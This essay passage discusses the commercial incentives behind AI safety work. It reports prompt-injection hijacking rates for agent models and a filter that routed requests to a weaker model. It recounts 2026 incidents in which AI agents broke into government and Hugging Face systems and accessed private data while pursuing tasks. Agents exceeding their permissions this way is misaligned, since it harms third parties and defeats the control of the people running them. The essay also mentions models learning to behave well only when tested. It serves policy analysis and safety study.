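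Two other results suggest more caution. The Decoder also reported that, on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic later published results from an updated version with hundreds of new attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did best on the updated test, at 1.0%, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5.

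Gray Swan also built a stronger automated attacker and let it practise on the 40 coding scenarios in the test. The attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 in 57% of attempts, or 13% when Anthropic turned on an extra check for hidden instructions. Anthropic reasonably considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, since it had 200 tries at each scenario. The results are still better than those for Fable 5, where the comparable figures were 87% and 34%.

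A filter meant to prevent cyberattacks sent about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful hijacking happened on that model, and none happened in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard for the public had made the product less safe for its user, a side effect that is easy to miss when a company tests each safeguard separately.

### The rogue agents of 2026

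Hijacked agents follow instructions from the wrong person, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents also did serious things that nobody had asked for. In June, one of them was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

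The Australian government made the Medicare breach public in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman. Agents may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI may not have been responsible for all of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

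The Medicare breach was one of many:

- The agent behind the Hugging Face break-in in July also got into four other public services, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.
- Agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and accessed US government websites, as reported in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026).
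- By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).
- In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months, reports Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

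These incidents were product failures, because someone who pays for help with health research does not want an agent that breaks into a government system. They were also small examples of what the field's founders feared, a capable machine that pursues its task by means nobody allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The incidents fall far short of an existential catastrophe, since nobody permanently lost control of anything, but a company now has a commercial reason to study the behaviour that could lead to one.

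The same incidents weaken the claim that customers and courts keep companies careful. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in was mainly the work of a research model that it used only internally. The model had no customers who could leave over its faults, so OpenAI faced no market penalty until the model harmed somebody else. OpenAI also took months to find or disclose some incidents, which suggests that it had spent too little on monitoring its agents.

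The problem did not quickly go away. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on. Other developers have the problem too. During one of the institute's own tests, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, and the model that went beyond its instructions was Anthropic's Mythos 5.

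### Fewer faults, fewer warnings

Some people who fear extinction think fixing visible faults could do more harm than good. In their view, governments and the public act when incidents like the Medicare breach alarm them, so safety work that prevents such incidents also prevents the alarm that would lead them to act.

Suppose a parliament will pass a strict law after ten serious incidents. If AI agents cause five a year, the law passes in two years. If a developer's safety work halves that rate, the law passes in four. If AI capable of permanently escaping human control arrives in the third year, the safety work has delayed the law until it is too late. This argument applies only to work on visible faults. Nobody expects research on verifying an international treaty, for example, to reduce the number of incidents.

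The example assumes that ten incidents would be enough, but alarm does not reliably produce good laws. Anthropic once hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would prompt governments to act, and it was disappointed. The argument also justifies letting people be harmed for a political effect that may never come. Supporters of the argument accept that companies must control their AI systems once those systems could take over, because a failure might then lead to a takeover instead of a warning. Nobody knows when that point will come, so deliberately leaving agents uncontrolled until then would be reckless.

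Governments could also get the warnings without more harm if companies had to disclose break-ins and near misses within days. Incidents were common enough in 2026 to provide warnings, but the public learned of several only months later. Faster disclosure would give governments more warnings from the same number of incidents, and companies could go on fixing the faults.

### Faster companies and more exposure

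Safety work can also help companies build and sell AI faster. RLHF is the best-known example, and work on prompt injection may be another. Few businesses would give an agent access to their email if attackers could hijack it in a third of attempts, but many might if the rate were one in 200.

Wider use could cancel the benefit of safer agents, so a company could report a falling attack success rate while the number of victims rises. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 cut the success rate of browser attacks from 31.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 63. If safer agents became so popular that attackers made 100 times as many attempts, there would be more successful hijackings than before.

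Defenders can answer that customers would also get 100 times as much useful work from the agents, and that companies might have sold unsafe agents anyway. People accept a similar tradeoff with cars, which became safer per mile while total mileage grew. The comparison works for harms that stay roughly in proportion to use, but not for extinction, because safer products could fund a race towards systems that nobody can control, and one failure would outweigh all the benefits. Whether the acceleration objection succeeds therefore depends mostly on how likely someone thinks an existential catastrophe is.

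A different worry is that safety work slows down only the companies that take it seriously and lets reckless ones take the lead. FAR.AI's results confirm that companies adopt safeguards unevenly, but the two with the strongest ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also among the most successful developers. So far, careful companies do not seem to have fallen far behind because of this kind of safeguard. That could change if a safeguard were much more expensive, and a legal minimum for everyone would remove the problem.

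### What donors should pay for

If companies will pay for commercial safety work anyway, charitable donors might do more good elsewhere. Suppose a donor spends $1 million on a defence against hijacking that a developer would otherwise have built six months later. The donation buys six months of better protection and saves the developer up to $1 million, which it can spend on anything. The same money could pay for research on how to monitor a treaty limiting AI, or for a campaign for stricter laws, neither of which a developer has much reason to fund.

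This is good advice to donors, but it is not an objection to the commercial work, because it assumes that companies will do that work and that the work is useful. The advice also needs qualifying, because companies have little reason to fund public comparisons that might embarrass them. According to FAR.AI, developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which does not show whether it is safer than a competitor's. Independent tests can therefore be neglected even for problems that companies are working on.

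The other qualification is that some companies don't do the work. Google and xAI had not matched safeguards that their competitors were already using. Donors would not need to fund new research to close that gap, because the methods exist. Publicity or a requirement in government contracts would probably achieve more, and FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that governments could include in those contracts.

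Research that could soon become profitable is harder for donors to judge, because they have to guess what companies will want in a year or two as well as what companies neglect today. For example, the incidents of 2026 gave companies a stronger commercial reason to study why agents exceed their instructions. Donations for this work filled a gap in 2023, but in 2027 they may pay for research that a developer would otherwise have funded.

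### Where the researchers go

Experienced researchers are harder to replace than money, so companies might do more damage by hiring them than by choosing what to fund. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* has 31 authors. Seventeen worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, nine for Gray Swan, and five for British or American government institutes. The government employees were also working on a problem that paying customers wanted solved.

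None of the 31 may otherwise have studied human extinction. Many people who work on the security of AI agents would probably have worked on some other kind of computer security. Company jobs reduce research on extreme risk only when they lead someone to give up that research or never start it. Nobody has followed enough careers to say how often that happens.

Researchers who worry about extinction can do useful work inside AI companies. When a model misbehaves, a hurried engineer might train it until the bad behaviour disappears from the tests, which could teach it to behave well only when tested. A researcher who fears deceptive AI is more likely to check for that. Working at a company also lets these researchers experiment on the most capable models, often before release.

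The talent objection is therefore most convincing for subjects that don't need those models, such as the theory of rational agents or the design of treaties. A theorist who joins a developer to improve a chatbot learns little that helps with theory, and a high salary makes it hard to return to that work.

### Companies that sell safety

Some people want to make more use of the profit motive by founding companies whose main product is safety. They point to computer security, where expensive break-ins created a large industry selling protection. They expect lawsuits, regulation and rogue agents to create a similar industry for AI.

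The best argument from supporters of commercial safety work is that charities are fragile. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a fortune from a cryptocurrency exchange, granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months, then collapsed with the exchange in 2022. A company with many customers can survive the loss of one. Supporters add that customers give faster and more honest feedback than donors, who may keep funding work that sounds important but helps nobody. A successful company can also make its founders rich enough to fund research that has no customers.

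Opponents reply that customers' feedback, though honest, is about near-term losses rather than extinction. A bank buys a monitoring tool to avoid losing money next month, and it will not pay extra for one that might also help prevent human extinction. A founder who cares about extinction may then make a series of small compromises, each easy to justify, until the company is an ordinary software business. Opponents often cite OpenAI, which started as a non-profit. Supporters can answer that OpenAI sells powerful AI, whereas a firm that sells only protection has no such product to race with.

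Gray Swan's work shows that a commercial tester can give a developer bad news. It built a tool that hijacked Anthropic's new model in more than half of attempts, and Anthropic published the result and plans to make the tougher test its main one for coding agents. Gray Swan also found a mistake in its own earlier evaluations, and Anthropic disclosed it. But a tester that depends on a few developers for business has a reason not to upset them. Developers sponsored Gray Swan's competition along with the British institute, and Anthropic decides which of Gray Swan's results appear in its system cards.

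For-profit companies are probably best suited to problems where a buyer can tell whether the product works. A business can count how many of its agents get hijacked before and after it buys a defence, but it cannot check whether a monitoring tool would catch a future system clever enough to behave well until it no longer had to. A seller could charge for such a tool whether or not it worked, so research on that danger still needs funders who are willing to pay for work that may report that a tool fails.
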